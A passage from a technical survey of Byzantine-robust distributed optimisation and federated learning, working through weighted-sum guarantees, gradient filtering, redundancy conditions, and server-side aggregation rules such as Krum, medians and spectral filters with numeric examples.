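The attack works only if nobody can rule out a loss as steep as D's. Suppose everyone knows that no honest loss has a slope above 1, as with the losses |x − 0|, |x − 4| and |x − 8|. Past 8, the three honest slopes add up to 3, and D can cancel at most 1 of that, so it cannot push the result beyond 8. Any exact method therefore needs some prior knowledge of what honest losses look like, and much of the later work consists of choosing what knowledge to assume.

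### Settling for a weighted sum

Su and Vaidya (2015) showed in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* that no algorithm can always minimise the honest nodes' average loss if even one node may be corrupt. In a version of their example, four nodes on a complete network have quadratic losses of the same shape, with minimisers −1, 0, 0 and 1, and all four, including the corrupt one, follow the algorithm. The correct answer is −⅓ if the node at 1 is corrupt and ⅓ if the node at −1 is corrupt. The two nodes at 0 receive the same messages in both cases, so they cannot reach the correct answer in both.

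Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal. The honest nodes must agree on a minimiser of some weighted sum of their losses,

Σ αᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over i in H,

where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. Equal weights would give the exact answer. With any other weights, the result still lies within the range of the honest nodes' individual minimisers, because outside that range all the honest slopes have the same sign and cannot cancel. On its own, this goal is very loose, since an algorithm could meet it by giving all the weight to one node. The useful measure is how many honest nodes are certain to have some influence.

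That number is at most |H| − F, where F is the largest number of corrupt nodes the algorithm must tolerate. The four nodes with minimisers −1, 0, 0 and 1 show why. The output must lie between −1 and 0 if the node at 1 is corrupt, and between 0 and 1 if the node at −1 is corrupt. The honest nodes at 0 cannot distinguish these cases, so they must output 0. If the node at 1 is in fact corrupt, the loss of the honest node at −1 slopes upwards at 0, while the other two honest losses are flat there. Nothing cancels that slope, so the loss of the node at −1 must have zero weight, and only two of the three honest nodes have any influence. For larger F, the proof places F honest nodes on one side of the rest and the corrupt nodes on the other. Those F honest nodes, which have the most unusual data, all get zero weight.

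On a complete network with more than 3F nodes, Su and Vaidya reach this limit. Each node sends a full description of its loss to all the others through Byzantine broadcast, a relaying protocol that gives all honest nodes the same version of every message. The nodes then look for a point x where the slopes add up to zero after discarding the F largest positive slopes and the F most negative ones. With the minimisers 0, 4, 8 and 68, that point is 6, where the slopes are 6, 2, −2 and −62. The nodes discard 6 and −62, and the other two cancel.

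The result, 6, is the minimiser for A, B and C with weights 0, ½ and ½. In general, the method guarantees that |H| − F honest nodes have weights of at least 1/(2(|H| − F)), which here means two weights of at least ¼. D has still moved the result from 4 to 6, but replacing 68 with a million would move it no further. Su and Vaidya also give an algorithm that needs fewer resources but guarantees influence to fewer honest nodes, for example two instead of four when three of ten nodes are corrupt.

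### Filtering with gradient steps

Sending whole loss functions through a relay protocol is impractical for large models or sparse networks. Sundaram and Gharesifard instead add a gradient step to W-MSR, the trimming rule for incomplete networks, and call the result local filtering. In each round, every honest node discards up to F values on each side of its own, as before, and computes the weighted average, vᵢ, of its own value and the remaining ones. It then moves a small step against the slope of its own loss at that average,

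xᵢ ← vᵢ − αₜ fᵢ′(vᵢ),

where αₜ is the step size in round t. Suppose A, B and C start at their minimisers, 0, 4 and 8, while D sends 68 to everyone, with F = 1 and a step size of 0.1. B discards 0 and 68, averages 4 and 8 to get 6, and then moves to 5.8, because its own loss has a slope of 2 at 6. In the same round, A moves from 0 to 3.6 and C from 8 to 6.2.

The method works against F-local Byzantine nodes if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust, the same condition that plain trimming required. The honest losses must also be convex with bounded slopes, and the step sizes must shrink to zero while adding up to infinity, as 1, ½, ⅓, … do. The honest nodes then approach agreement, and their values end up within the range of their individual minimisers, whatever the corrupt nodes do. If there are at most F corrupt nodes in total and they must send the same value to all their neighbours, (F + 1, F +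 1)-robustness is enough for this guarantee, and agreement cannot be guaranteed without it.

Agreement is harder to maintain here than in plain trimming because every gradient step pulls the honest nodes apart again. For the broadcast case, Sundaram and Gharesifard bound the gap D between the largest and smallest honest values by

D(t + m) ≤ (1 − ηᵐ/2) · D(t) + 2mαL,

where m is the number of honest nodes, η the smallest weight in any average, L the steepest honest slope and α the largest step size from round t onwards. The first term is the shrinking due to averaging, and the second is the most that the gradient steps can add. As the step sizes go to zero, so does the gap.

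Once the honest nodes are close together, they cannot stay above the largest honest minimiser. Every honest loss slopes upwards there, so each gradient step moves a node down, and filtering never raises a node's average above the largest honest value. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the nodes can return from any distance to the range between the smallest and largest honest minimisers. The same argument applies in reverse below the smallest.

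### Unequal and changing weights

If D keeps sending 68, A, B and C converge to 6 rather than 4. They all discard D's value, so the error comes from how the honest nodes filter one another's values. A's loss pulls it towards 0, so its value is always the lowest, and B and C discard it in every round, while A keeps theirs. A's gradient steps therefore move only A, and the next average pulls it back towards B and C. B and C in effect train without A, so all three converge to the midpoint of B's and C's minimisers, which is 6.

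Plain gossip avoids this by using symmetric weights, which give each node as much influence on the others as they have on it. A node that filters decides by itself which values to discard, so a neighbour may still use its value after it discards the neighbour's. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that under fixed weights that are not balanced in this way, the nodes minimise Σ qᵢ fᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of node i's value in the result of repeated averaging without gradient steps. For A, B and C, these shares are 0, ½ and ½.

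Filtering lets the weights vary, because the values a node discards depend on what its neighbours send. In plain trimming this is harmless, since the nodes stop moving once they agree. With gradient steps, each set of weights has its own minimiser, so an attacker who can switch between two sets can make the nodes move back and forth between their minimisers.

Sundaram and Gharesifard demonstrate this on a complete network of five nodes with F = 1. Three honest nodes have the loss x², a fourth has (x − 9)², and the fifth is corrupt. The average of the honest nodes' losses is lowest at x = 2.25. At first the corrupt node copies the value of the three nodes with loss x². The fourth node's value is then the only one above theirs, so they discard it, and all four honest nodes move towards 0. When they are close to 0, the corrupt node switches to a value above the fourth node's. The three nodes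 now discard the corrupt value and use the fourth node's, so all four honest nodes drift upwards, to about 2.5 if they weight all the values they keep equally. The corrupt node then goes back to copying, and the cycle repeats.

Each swing takes longer than the last because the step sizes shrink, but the swings never stop because the step sizes sum to infinity. The honest nodes keep getting closer to one another and stay between 0 and 9, so the attack violates neither part of the guarantee.

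### The cost of ignoring outliers

A cleverer rule than filtering could not always find the honest optimum either. Sundaram and Gharesifard consider every algorithm that always brings the honest nodes to agreement within the range of their minimisers. Let T be the largest set of nodes that could all be corrupt under the F-local bound. Suppose that all n nodes are honest, those in T with the loss (x − b)² and the others with (x − a)². The messages are the same as if the nodes in T were corrupt and only pretending to have that loss. In that case the output would have to be a, so it must be a here too, although the true optimum is further towards b by

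(|T|/n) · |b − a|.

On a complete network, T has only F nodes, so the error is small when F is a small share of n. On a sparse network, the error can be much larger. In one of their examples, a core of 3K nodes forms a complete network, and each of K outer nodes is linked to three core nodes that no other outer node is linked to. The graph is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1. But every core node has exactly one outer neighbour, so all the outer nodes, a quarter of the network, could be corrupt without violating the 1-local bound. If the core nodes have their minimisers at 0 and the outer nodes at 12, any such algorithm outputs 0 even when every node is honest, although the optimum is 3. Enlarging the network does not reduce this error.

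Finding T in a given network is NP-hard, so a designer may not know how large this loss of accuracy could be. In random graphs with slightly more links than connectivity requires, T's share of the nodes approaches zero as the network grows, so this particular obstacle matters little.

### Redundant losses

The methods of 2015 and 2016 handle models with a single parameter and do not extend easily to more. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, take a different approach that works for any number of parameters. They keep the original goal of exactly minimising the honest nodes' total loss, and ask which loss functions make this possible. They mainly study the setting with a server and fewer than half of the nodes corrupt. If fewer than a third are corrupt, nodes on a complete network can use Byzantine broadcast to run the same algorithms without a server.

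Their answer is a property called 2F-redundancy. For convex, differentiable losses, it means that for every group S of at least n − F nodes and every subgroup Ŝ of at least n − 2F of them,

argmin Σ fᵢ(x) over i in Ŝ = argmin Σ fᵢ(x) over i in S,

where argmin denotes the set of points at which the sum is lowest. In other words, any n − 2F nodes have enough information to find the answer for everyone.

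For example, suppose four sensors are used to locate a point (u, v) in a plane, and each can measure only one combination of the coordinates. Their correct measurements are u = 1, v = 2, u + v = 3 and v − u = 1. Each sensor's loss is its squared error, so its minimisers form a line. Any two of these lines meet only at (1, 2). With n = 4 and F = 1, n − 2F is 2, so the losses are 2F-redundant.

Now the third sensor is corrupt and reports u + v = 5. The server looks for three sensors of which every pair gives the same location. The three honest sensors pass this test. Any group that includes the false line fails, because its two honest lines meet at (1, 2), which is not on the false line. The general algorithm likewise looks for a group of n − F nodes and a point that minimises the total loss of every subgroup of n − 2F. Such a group includes at least n − 2F honest nodes, and by redundancy the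 minimiser of their total loss also minimises the total for all honest nodes. This argument does not require convexity, but the search takes a great deal of computation. With 20 nodes and F = 4, there are 125,970 subgroups of 12.

Redundancy is also necessary for exact tolerance, and the proof has two parts. Suppose first that all nodes are honest and an exact algorithm outputs x*. The algorithm would also output x* if node i were corrupt but behaved in the same way. So x* minimises the total loss both with and without node i, and the slope of fᵢ must be zero at x*. Since this holds for every node, all the losses must share a minimiser.

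A shared minimiser is not enough, however. Suppose that two of the four sensors measure u = 1, a third measures v = 2, and the fourth is corrupt and reports v = 5. The point (1, 2) fits the first three reports, and (1, 5) fits the first two and the fourth, so the server cannot tell whether the third or the fourth sensor is corrupt. In general, if some n − 2F honest nodes share an additional minimiser that the other honest nodes lack, F corrupt nodes can all report that point as their minimiser. The server then cannot distinguish them from the F honest nodes that lack it.

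This is consistent with the theorem that a false loss can be undetectable, because that theorem allows honest losses to be anything. With redundancy, honest nodes confirm one another's information, and a false loss either leaves the answer unchanged or conflicts with too many others. Gupta and Vaidya compare this to error-correcting codes, which can repair F wrong symbols if any two valid codewords differ in at least 2F + 1 places.

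Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, replace the exhaustive search with a simple rule for a complete network without a server. Each node discards the F estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then goes to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. In the sensor example, each honest sensor would slide along its own line until all of them met at (1, 2). The proof requires 2F-redundancy and also

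F/(n − F) < (1 − √(1 + λ/μ))²,

where λ measures the least curvature of the average honest loss and μ the greatest curvature of any single one. Even in the best case, λ = μ, this allows at most 14.6 per cent of the nodes to be corrupt. If λ is a tenth of μ, tolerating one corrupt node takes a network of 421. Gupta and colleagues left incomplete networks for later work.

### Approximate redundancy

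Noise in the measurements would keep the four lines from meeting at one point. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, therefore allow the two sets of minimisers in the definition to be up to ε apart. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the losses have this (2F, ε)-redundancy, and that this redundancy is enough to guarantee an error of at most 2ε.

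For four nodes with quadratic losses, minimisers 0, 4, 8 and 12, and F = 1, ε is the largest difference between the mean of any three minimisers and the mean of any two of those three. It is 3.33, the difference between the mean of 0, 4 and 12 and the mean of 0 and 4. If the node at 8 is corrupt and reports −8, the server receives 0, 4, 12 and −8, and either 12 or −8 could be false. The honest average is 5.33 if −8 is false and −1.33 if 12 is false. Any value the server chooses is therefore wrong by at least 3.33 in one of these cases.

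The algorithm that guarantees 2ε finds the minimiser for each group of n − F nodes and measures how far it is from the minimisers of the group's subgroups of n − 2F. It outputs the minimiser for which the largest of these distances is smallest. Here the groups with averages 5.33 and −1.33 tie, and picking the wrong one produces an error of 6.67, exactly 2ε. Faster methods have weaker guarantees. One adds up only the n − F shortest gradients in each round. With 20 nodes, four of them corrupt, and losses that all curve equally in every direction, Liu and colleagues' proven bound for this rule is 40ε.

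For losses with no redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya offer a guarantee about the loss instead of the location of the minimum. If all losses are non-negative, the server can pick the n − F nodes whose total loss has the lowest minimum and output the point where it occurs. At that point, the total loss of all but at most F honest nodes is no higher than the minimum total loss of all the honest nodes. The point may still be far from the honest optimum. If A, B and C report 0, 4 and 8 and D reports 10, the server picks 4, 8 and 10 because they are closest together, and outputs 7.33 instead of 4.

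### When data are redundant

Sensors that observe the same object are the clearest case of redundancy. Engineers had already proved the equivalent condition for noiseless linear sensors, which is that any n − 2F of them must be enough to determine the system's state. A designer can often meet this condition by installing more sensors.

Liu and colleagues point out that in machine learning, 2F-redundancy holds when every node's data come from the same distribution, which is rare in practice. Even then, it holds exactly only for the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nodes compute their losses from finite samples, and two samples from one distribution almost never have the same minimiser. Larger samples make ε smaller only if the distributions are the same. If hospitals treat different kinds of patients, collecting more records from each will not remove the gap between their minimisers.

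Under exact redundancy, cooperation is useful only if individual nodes cannot determine the answer alone, as in the sensor example, where each node's data gave only one line. If each honest loss has only one minimiser, they must all share it, so every honest node can find the answer from its own data. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, note that such nodes need not exchange any messages.

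Su and Vaidya propose creating redundancy by giving several nodes the same data. With F = 1 and two loss functions, for example, three nodes could hold each function. In every round, all the nodes broadcast their slopes. At most one of the three slopes reported for each function is false, so the majority gives the true one. More efficient codes store mixtures of the functions instead of plain copies. The honest nodes then follow ordinary gradient descent on the exact average of the original functions, which need not share a minimiser. The network need not be complete, but it must be connected well enough for Byzantine broadcast. The nodes must also share their data before training, so the method cannot be used when the data are private or too large to move.

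## Robust statistics at a central server, 2016 to 2018

When all nodes draw their data from one distribution, their losses are nearly redundant even if they share no data. At any x, each honest node's gradient is then a noisy measurement of the same vector, the gradient of the expected loss over that distribution. In the server setting, protecting against corrupt nodes therefore becomes a problem that statisticians already knew. In every round, the server receives one vector per node, some of them false, and must estimate the mean of the honest ones. Below, m is the number of nodes, F the largest number that may be corrupt, α = F/m their share, n the number of examples on each node, and d the number of parameters.

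A good estimate in every round is enough for good training. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that if the estimate is always within Δ of the true gradient, then after T rounds the model's distance from the best x is at most

(1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ · D₀ + 2Δ/λ,

where D₀ is the starting distance, and λ and L are the least and greatest curvature of the expected loss. If λ = L = 1, the first term halves in each round. A model that starts 10 away from the best x, with Δ = 0.01, is within about 0.03 of it after ten rounds. From then on, only a smaller Δ can make it more accurate.

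### Seven gradients, two of them false

Suppose seven nodes train a model with two parameters. The honest nodes A to E send (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 5), whose average is (3, 3). Two colluding corrupt nodes, Q and P, send (27, −15) and (7, 0). The average of all seven vectors is (7, 0), the same vector that P sent.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one corrupt node can control a weighted average as easily as a plain one, unless its weight is zero. They also consider a server that picks the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one corrupt node but not against two. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the received vectors. As in the example, corrupt node Q can therefore pull the average away from the honest vectors while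 corrupt node P sends that average, and the server picks P's vector.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues avoid this trap by ignoring long distances. Their rule, Krum, has three steps:

1. For each vector, the server computes the squared distances to all the others.
2. It adds up the m − F − 2 smallest of them to get the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as its estimate.

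With m = 7 and F = 2, each score is the sum of three squared distances.

| Node | Vector | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | 4, 5, 18 | 27 |
| B | (1, 3) | 4, 5, 10 | 19 |
| C | (3, 2) | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| D | (4, 4) | 5, 5, 10 | 20 |
| E | (6, 5) | 5, 18, 26 | 49 |
| P | (7, 0) | 20, 25, 26 | 71 |
| Q | (27, −15) | 625, 841, 865 | 2,331 |

Krum outputs C's vector, (3, 2), which is 1 away from the honest average.

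Krum can also pick a false vector. If P and Q had both sent (3, 1), each would score 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, and Krum would pick one of their vectors. But a false vector has at most F − 1 other corrupt vectors among its m − F − 2 nearest neighbours, so at least m − 2F − 1 of those neighbours are honest. To get a low score, it must be close to them, which limits the harm it can do.

The rule requires 2F + 2 < m, so up to 498 of a thousand nodes can be corrupt. It takes on the order of m²(d + log m) operations because the server compares every pair of vectors.

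Blanchard and colleagues guarantee that Krum's output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient g, so that a small step reduces the loss. Their proof requires

s · √(2(m − F + [F(m − F − 2) + F²(m − F − 1)]/(m − 2F − 2))) < ‖g‖,

where s is the typical (root mean square) distance of one honest gradient from g. For seven nodes with two corrupt, the square root is 7.3. In the example, s is about 2.4 and the honest average has length 4.2, so the guarantee does not apply, even though Krum did well. With 1,000 nodes and F = 100, the true gradient must be 157 times as long as the typical error of a single node. Larger batches reduce that error, but only with the square root of the batch size. The true gradient also shrinks to zero as training approaches the minimum, so with any fixed batch size the condition eventually fails. Noise that nodes add for privacy makes it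 harder still to satisfy, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) works out the corresponding constant for each rule in its experiments.

Later proofs dropped this condition. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) studies a variant of Krum that leaves out the F farthest vectors instead of F + 1 and tolerates any F below m/2. The squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most

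6(1 + F/(m − 2F))

times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their average. For 1,000 nodes and F = 100, this factor is 6.75, so the error is at most 2.6 times the honest nodes' typical distance from their average.

Even when no node is corrupt, Krum uses the gradient of a single node and discards the others, so adding nodes hardly reduces the noise. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the vectors with the lowest scores. In the example, averaging five vectors leaves out only P and Q and gives (3, 3). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with bounds never worse than Krum's and better in realistic cases. They write that no guarantee existed before, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly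 modified version.

Krum also relies on some vectors being entirely correct. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that may affect different nodes in different coordinates. For example, if two of seven nodes are wrong in each coordinate, and which two varies, four coordinates are enough to corrupt every vector. The paper proves that such corruption can defeat any rule that returns one of the received vectors. A median taken separately in each coordinate withstands it, because most of the values in each coordinate are still correct.

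### The geometric median of means

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, combine averaging with a median for vectors:

1. The server divides the nodes into k groups of equal size.
2. It averages the gradients within each group.
3. It takes the geometric median of the k averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them.

The rule is robust because step 3 uses plain distances, not squared ones, so every point pulls on the result equally hard, however far away it is. Squared distances would give the mean, where a point's pull is proportional to its distance.

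One corrupt node can spoil its group, so the server needs more than 2F groups. With seven nodes and F = 2, groups of equal size must contain one node each, and the rule reduces to a plain geometric median. The result is about (3.30, 2.16), which is 0.89 from the honest average. If Q sent a vector a million times as long in the same direction, the result would hardly change.

Chen and colleagues prove that if all but a share a of the points lie within a distance r of some target, the geometric median lies within

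r · 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

of that target. The factor is 2.25 when a tenth of the points are bad, 6 when four tenths are, and grows without limit as a approaches one half.

Using more groups lets the server tolerate more corrupt nodes but makes each group's average noisier. With 1,000 nodes, 100 of them corrupt, the server could form 250 groups of four. At most 100 groups would then contain a corrupt node, and averaging four gradients would halve the noise. With only two corrupt nodes, five groups of 200 would be enough, and their averages would be far less noisy. For any fixed ε > 0, the method tolerates F corrupt nodes if 2(1 + ε)F ≤ m. The final error is of order √(dF/N), where N = nm is the total number of examples, compared with √(d/N) for training without corruption. The geometric median has no general formula, so the server approximates it iteratively, using on the order of md + Fd·log³N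 operations per round.

The hardest part of the proof is dealing with reused data. The nodes compute every gradient from the same stored examples, and false messages in earlier rounds influence the next x, so from the second round on, the honest gradients are no longer independent samples. Chen and colleagues solve this by showing that the estimate is accurate at every possible x simultaneously, including any x that the corrupt nodes steer the training toward. Blanchard and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming that nodes draw fresh data in every round.

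### The median and the trimmed mean in each coordinate

Yin and colleagues analyse two simpler rules, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate.

In order, the first coordinates in the example are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 27, and the second coordinates are −15, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median is (4, 2), a vector that no node sent. Discarding two numbers at each end leaves 3, 4 and 6 in the first list and 1, 2 and 3 in the second, so the trimmed mean is (4.33, 2). The median is off by 1.41 and the trimmed mean by 1.67, both toward the false vectors, because the server discards honest values at one end to match the false ones at the other.

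Both rules tolerate any share of corrupt nodes below one half, given enough nodes and data, and take only about md operations per round. The trimmed mean needs an upper bound on the share of corrupt nodes to choose β. The median does not need this bound, but its guarantee includes an additional error term.

### How accurate a server can be

Yin and colleagues also establish the best accuracy that any rule can achieve. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, no method can guarantee an error below

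α/√n + 1/√(nm).

Both terms come from noise in the gradients. Each node averages n examples, so an honest gradient typically differs from the true one by about 1/√n. Corrupt nodes can hide false gradients within this spread, and because they make up a share α of all nodes, they can shift the estimate by about α/√n. The other term, 1/√(nm), is the ordinary sampling error of nm examples.

Here are the rates for α = 0.1, n = 100 and m = 1,000, when the expected loss is strongly convex (λ > 0):

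| Method | Order of the error | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.010 + 0.003 |
| Trimmed mean | α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.010 + 0.003 |
| Median | α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n | 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.010 |
| Geometric median of means | √α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.032 + 0.003 |

Even at the best possible rate, corruption contributes about three times as much error as sampling. The corruption term exceeds the sampling term whenever more than √m nodes are corrupt, which here means more than 31. Adding nodes while keeping the same fraction corrupt reduces only the sampling term. Quadrupling the number of examples on each node would halve both terms.

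The median's error has an extra 1/n term because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging more examples makes the distribution of each node's gradient more symmetric, and the term becomes harmless once n is at least about as large as m. With only 100 examples per node, the term is as large as the damage from corruption. But the median's proof requires only that the gradients have bounded variance and skewness, whereas the trimmed mean's proof requires extreme values to be exponentially rare. For the trimmed mean, the server must also choose β at least as large as α, and β then replaces α in the error.

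Another method by Yin and colleagues needs only one round of communication. Each node trains a model on its own data and sends it to the server, which takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. They prove that this method has the same error rate as the median rule with repeated rounds when the losses are quadratic. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove only that the rules with repeated rounds reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be a good minimum.

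Their first experiment, from 2018, trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 nodes. Two nodes had wrong labels, with every digit y changed to 9 − y, but otherwise followed the algorithm. The wrong labels reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0 per cent to 76.8 per cent. Using the median instead raised accuracy to 87.2 per cent, and using the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9 per cent. These nodes only had poisoned data, however, and from 2019 researchers designed false gradients that defeated both rules.

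### What goes wrong in many dimensions

The table above leaves out the number of parameters, which matters a great deal for modern models. Suppose honest vectors have 10,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector then has length about √10,000 = 100. An adversary replaces 1 per cent of a very large sample with the vector (1, 1, …, 1).

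This false vector looks ordinary because its length is 100 and a value of 1 is unremarkable in any coordinate. Yet it moves the mean by 0.01 in every coordinate, and across 10,000 coordinates these errors add up to a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The coordinate-wise median does slightly worse than the mean, moving by about 0.013 in every coordinate, or 1.3 in total. The best possible error for 1 per cent corruption is of order 0.01, whatever the dimension.

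The geometric median fails in the same example. Each false vector pulls the estimate towards itself with a force of 1, while the honest vectors lie in all directions and their pulls cancel. If the estimate moves a distance δ towards the false vectors, each honest vector pulls it back with a force of only about δ/100, since it is 100 away. The forces balance when 0.99 × δ/100 = 0.01, which gives a δ of about 1. In general, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) explain in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the geometric median, like the coordinate-wise median, can have an error of order ε√d when a share ε of the sample is false.

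The Tukey median, proposed in 1975, avoids this loss by considering every direction instead of only the d coordinate axes. But Diakonikolas and Kane note that computing it is NP-hard and that approximations get worse as the dimension grows.

### Spectral filtering

In the example, the false vectors stand out only along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), where they lie 100 from the centre and nearly all the honest vectors lie within 4. The false vectors raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100 and leave it close to 1 in every perpendicular direction. The server doesn't know the direction in advance, but it can find it with a standard calculation, because the direction of largest variance is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

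Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 2016:

1. Compute the mean of the vectors and the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is no larger than honest vectors could plausibly produce, output the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove the vectors that lie farthest out in that direction, and return to step 1.

The filter works because false vectors cannot shift the mean without increasing the variance. If a share ε of the vectors shifts the mean by δ, those vectors must lie about δ/ε from the mean of the others on average, which adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift. If the server accepts a variance of at most V, the false vectors that survive the filter can shift the mean by at most about √(εV), which does not depend on the dimension.

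When the honest vectors are known to be normally distributed, the server can apply a stricter test, and Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an error nearly proportional to ε in any number of dimensions. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) also gives a fast method. Its error is within a factor of order √(log d) of the best possible when the honest vectors vary equally in all directions.

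The variance of the seven gradients is largest in the direction (0.81, −0.59), where it is 108. In that direction, Q lies 25 from the average and every other node lies within 7. P is exactly at the average, so it looks like the most trustworthy node. The server removes Q. The average of the remaining six vectors is (3.67, 2.5), and their largest variance is 5.2, close to the 5.1 of the five honest vectors alone. A server with a threshold of 6 therefore stops here. P remains, but without Q it shifts the average by only 0.83.

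| Rule | Estimate | Distance from (3, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (7, 0) | 5.00 |
| Trimmed mean | (4.33, 2) | 1.67 |
| Median in each coordinate | (4, 2) | 1.41 |
| Krum | (3, 2) | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | (3.30, 2.16) | 0.89 |
| Filter | (3.67, 2.5) | 0.83 |
| Multi-Krum, five vectors | (3, 3) | 0.00 |

This ranking depends on what the corrupt nodes send. If P and Q had both sent (3, 1), Krum would have missed the honest average by 2, while the plain mean would have missed by 0.57.

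### Filtered gradients

Two years after the first filters appeared, *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2018) applied one to the gradients in every training round. Each gradient vector starts with a weight of 1. The server measures how far each vector lies from a weighted average of the others, in the directions where the vectors are most spread out, and lowers the weights of the distant ones. It then drops every vector whose weight is ½ or less. If at most a fraction α ≤ ¼ of the vectors are false, the result differs from the average of all the true gradients by at most a constant multiple of σ√α, where σ² is the largest variance of the true gradients in any direction.

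The final error is of order

√(F/N) + √(d/N),

which improves on the √(dF/N) of the geometric median of means because F no longer multiplies d. If F is at most about d, the corrupt nodes do not change the order of the error at all. With 1,000 nodes, 100 of them corrupt, 100 examples per node and 300 parameters, the two terms are 0.03 and 0.05, whereas √(dF/N) is 0.55.

The theorem also requires N to be at least about d², up to logarithmic factors. The 100,000 examples in this calculation are just enough for 300 parameters, but a model with a million parameters would need a trillion. Su and Xu show that their approach cannot avoid this requirement under their assumptions about the gradients. If extreme gradients are rarer still, about d examples are enough. Like the geometric median result, the theorem covers only strongly convex expected losses.

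Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, compared several of these rules under one assumption, that gradient variance is bounded in every direction. This assumption allows more extreme gradients than that of Yin and colleagues, so the best possible dependence on corruption worsens from α to √α. The next table again uses α = 0.1, n = 100 and m = 1,000, now with 100 parameters, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

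| Method | Order of the error | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median or trimmed mean in each coordinate | √(αd/n + d²/(nm)) | 0.45 |
| Filter | √(α/n + d²/(nm)) | 0.32 |
| Filter on the averages of random groups | √(α/n + d/(nm)) | 0.04 |
| Best possible | √(α/n + d/(nm)) | 0.04 |

The filter removes the factor d from the corruption term but not from the sampling term. Zhu and colleagues also remove it from the sampling term by dividing the nodes into random groups and filtering the groups' averages, much as Chen and colleagues had averaged within groups before taking a geometric median. The resulting rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Zhu and colleagues show that the median and a less accurate filter withstand corruption of up to half the nodes, but they do not show this for their most accurate version.

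Filtering also takes far more computation. Zhu and colleagues give its complexity as of order αm²d³ per aggregation, or about 10¹¹ operations in this example, compared with 10⁵ for the median. They note that faster solvers could reduce it to about md without losing accuracy.

### What these rules take for granted

These rules all require every message to reach one trusted machine. Krum compares all pairs of vectors, and the filter searches for a direction common to all of them. Blanchard and colleagues suggest protecting the server itself by running several copies of it, but every copy must process the same messages. On a network, each node would have to apply the rule to its neighbours' messages alone, which researchers began to try in 2018.

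The rules also need many messages. Krum requires at least five to withstand one corrupt node, and Su and Xu's filter requires four for every corrupt one. To reach the best accuracy, a server needs many more, because it must estimate ordinary variation from the honest vectors. Seven vectors with a million coordinates vary in at most six directions around their average, and the direction of largest variance may simply point toward the longest honest gradient.

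Apart from the coordinate-wise median, each rule requires an upper limit on the number of corrupt nodes. The server uses this limit to choose how many vectors Krum compares, how many groups to form or how many values to trim. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from records of past failures, but an attacker could corrupt more nodes than those records would predict. The server loses some accuracy if the estimate is too high and can lose all protection if it is too low.

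The most restrictive assumption is that honest nodes have similar data. Every error rate above falls as n grows, but only if all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. Su and Xu's bound of order σ√α for a single aggregation still holds when the distributions differ, but σ then includes the differences between them.

Heterogeneity also makes honest nodes look corrupt. In the seven-node example, E's data may simply be unusual. If the server expected honest vectors to have a largest variance of 4 instead of 6, the filter would remove Q, then P, then E, and output (2.25, 2.5). This output is slightly farther from the honest average than the estimate that still included P.

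## Attacks hidden in ordinary variation, and the replies, 2019 to 2025

Even when all nodes draw their data from one distribution, random batches make honest gradients vary. The theorems of 2017 and 2018 allow for this by guaranteeing that the server's estimate differs from the true gradient by at most some multiple of the spread of the honest gradients. In 2019, two groups showed that errors of this size, repeated in every round, can ruin training. As before, m is the number of nodes, F is the largest number that may be corrupt, and α = F/m.

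### A shift smaller than the spread

The attackers in earlier tests had mostly sent values far from the honest ones. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had all the corrupt nodes send the same vector, the honest mean shifted by about one standard deviation in every coordinate. The attacker does not need to see the honest messages, because the corrupt nodes hold data from the same distribution and can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own gradients.

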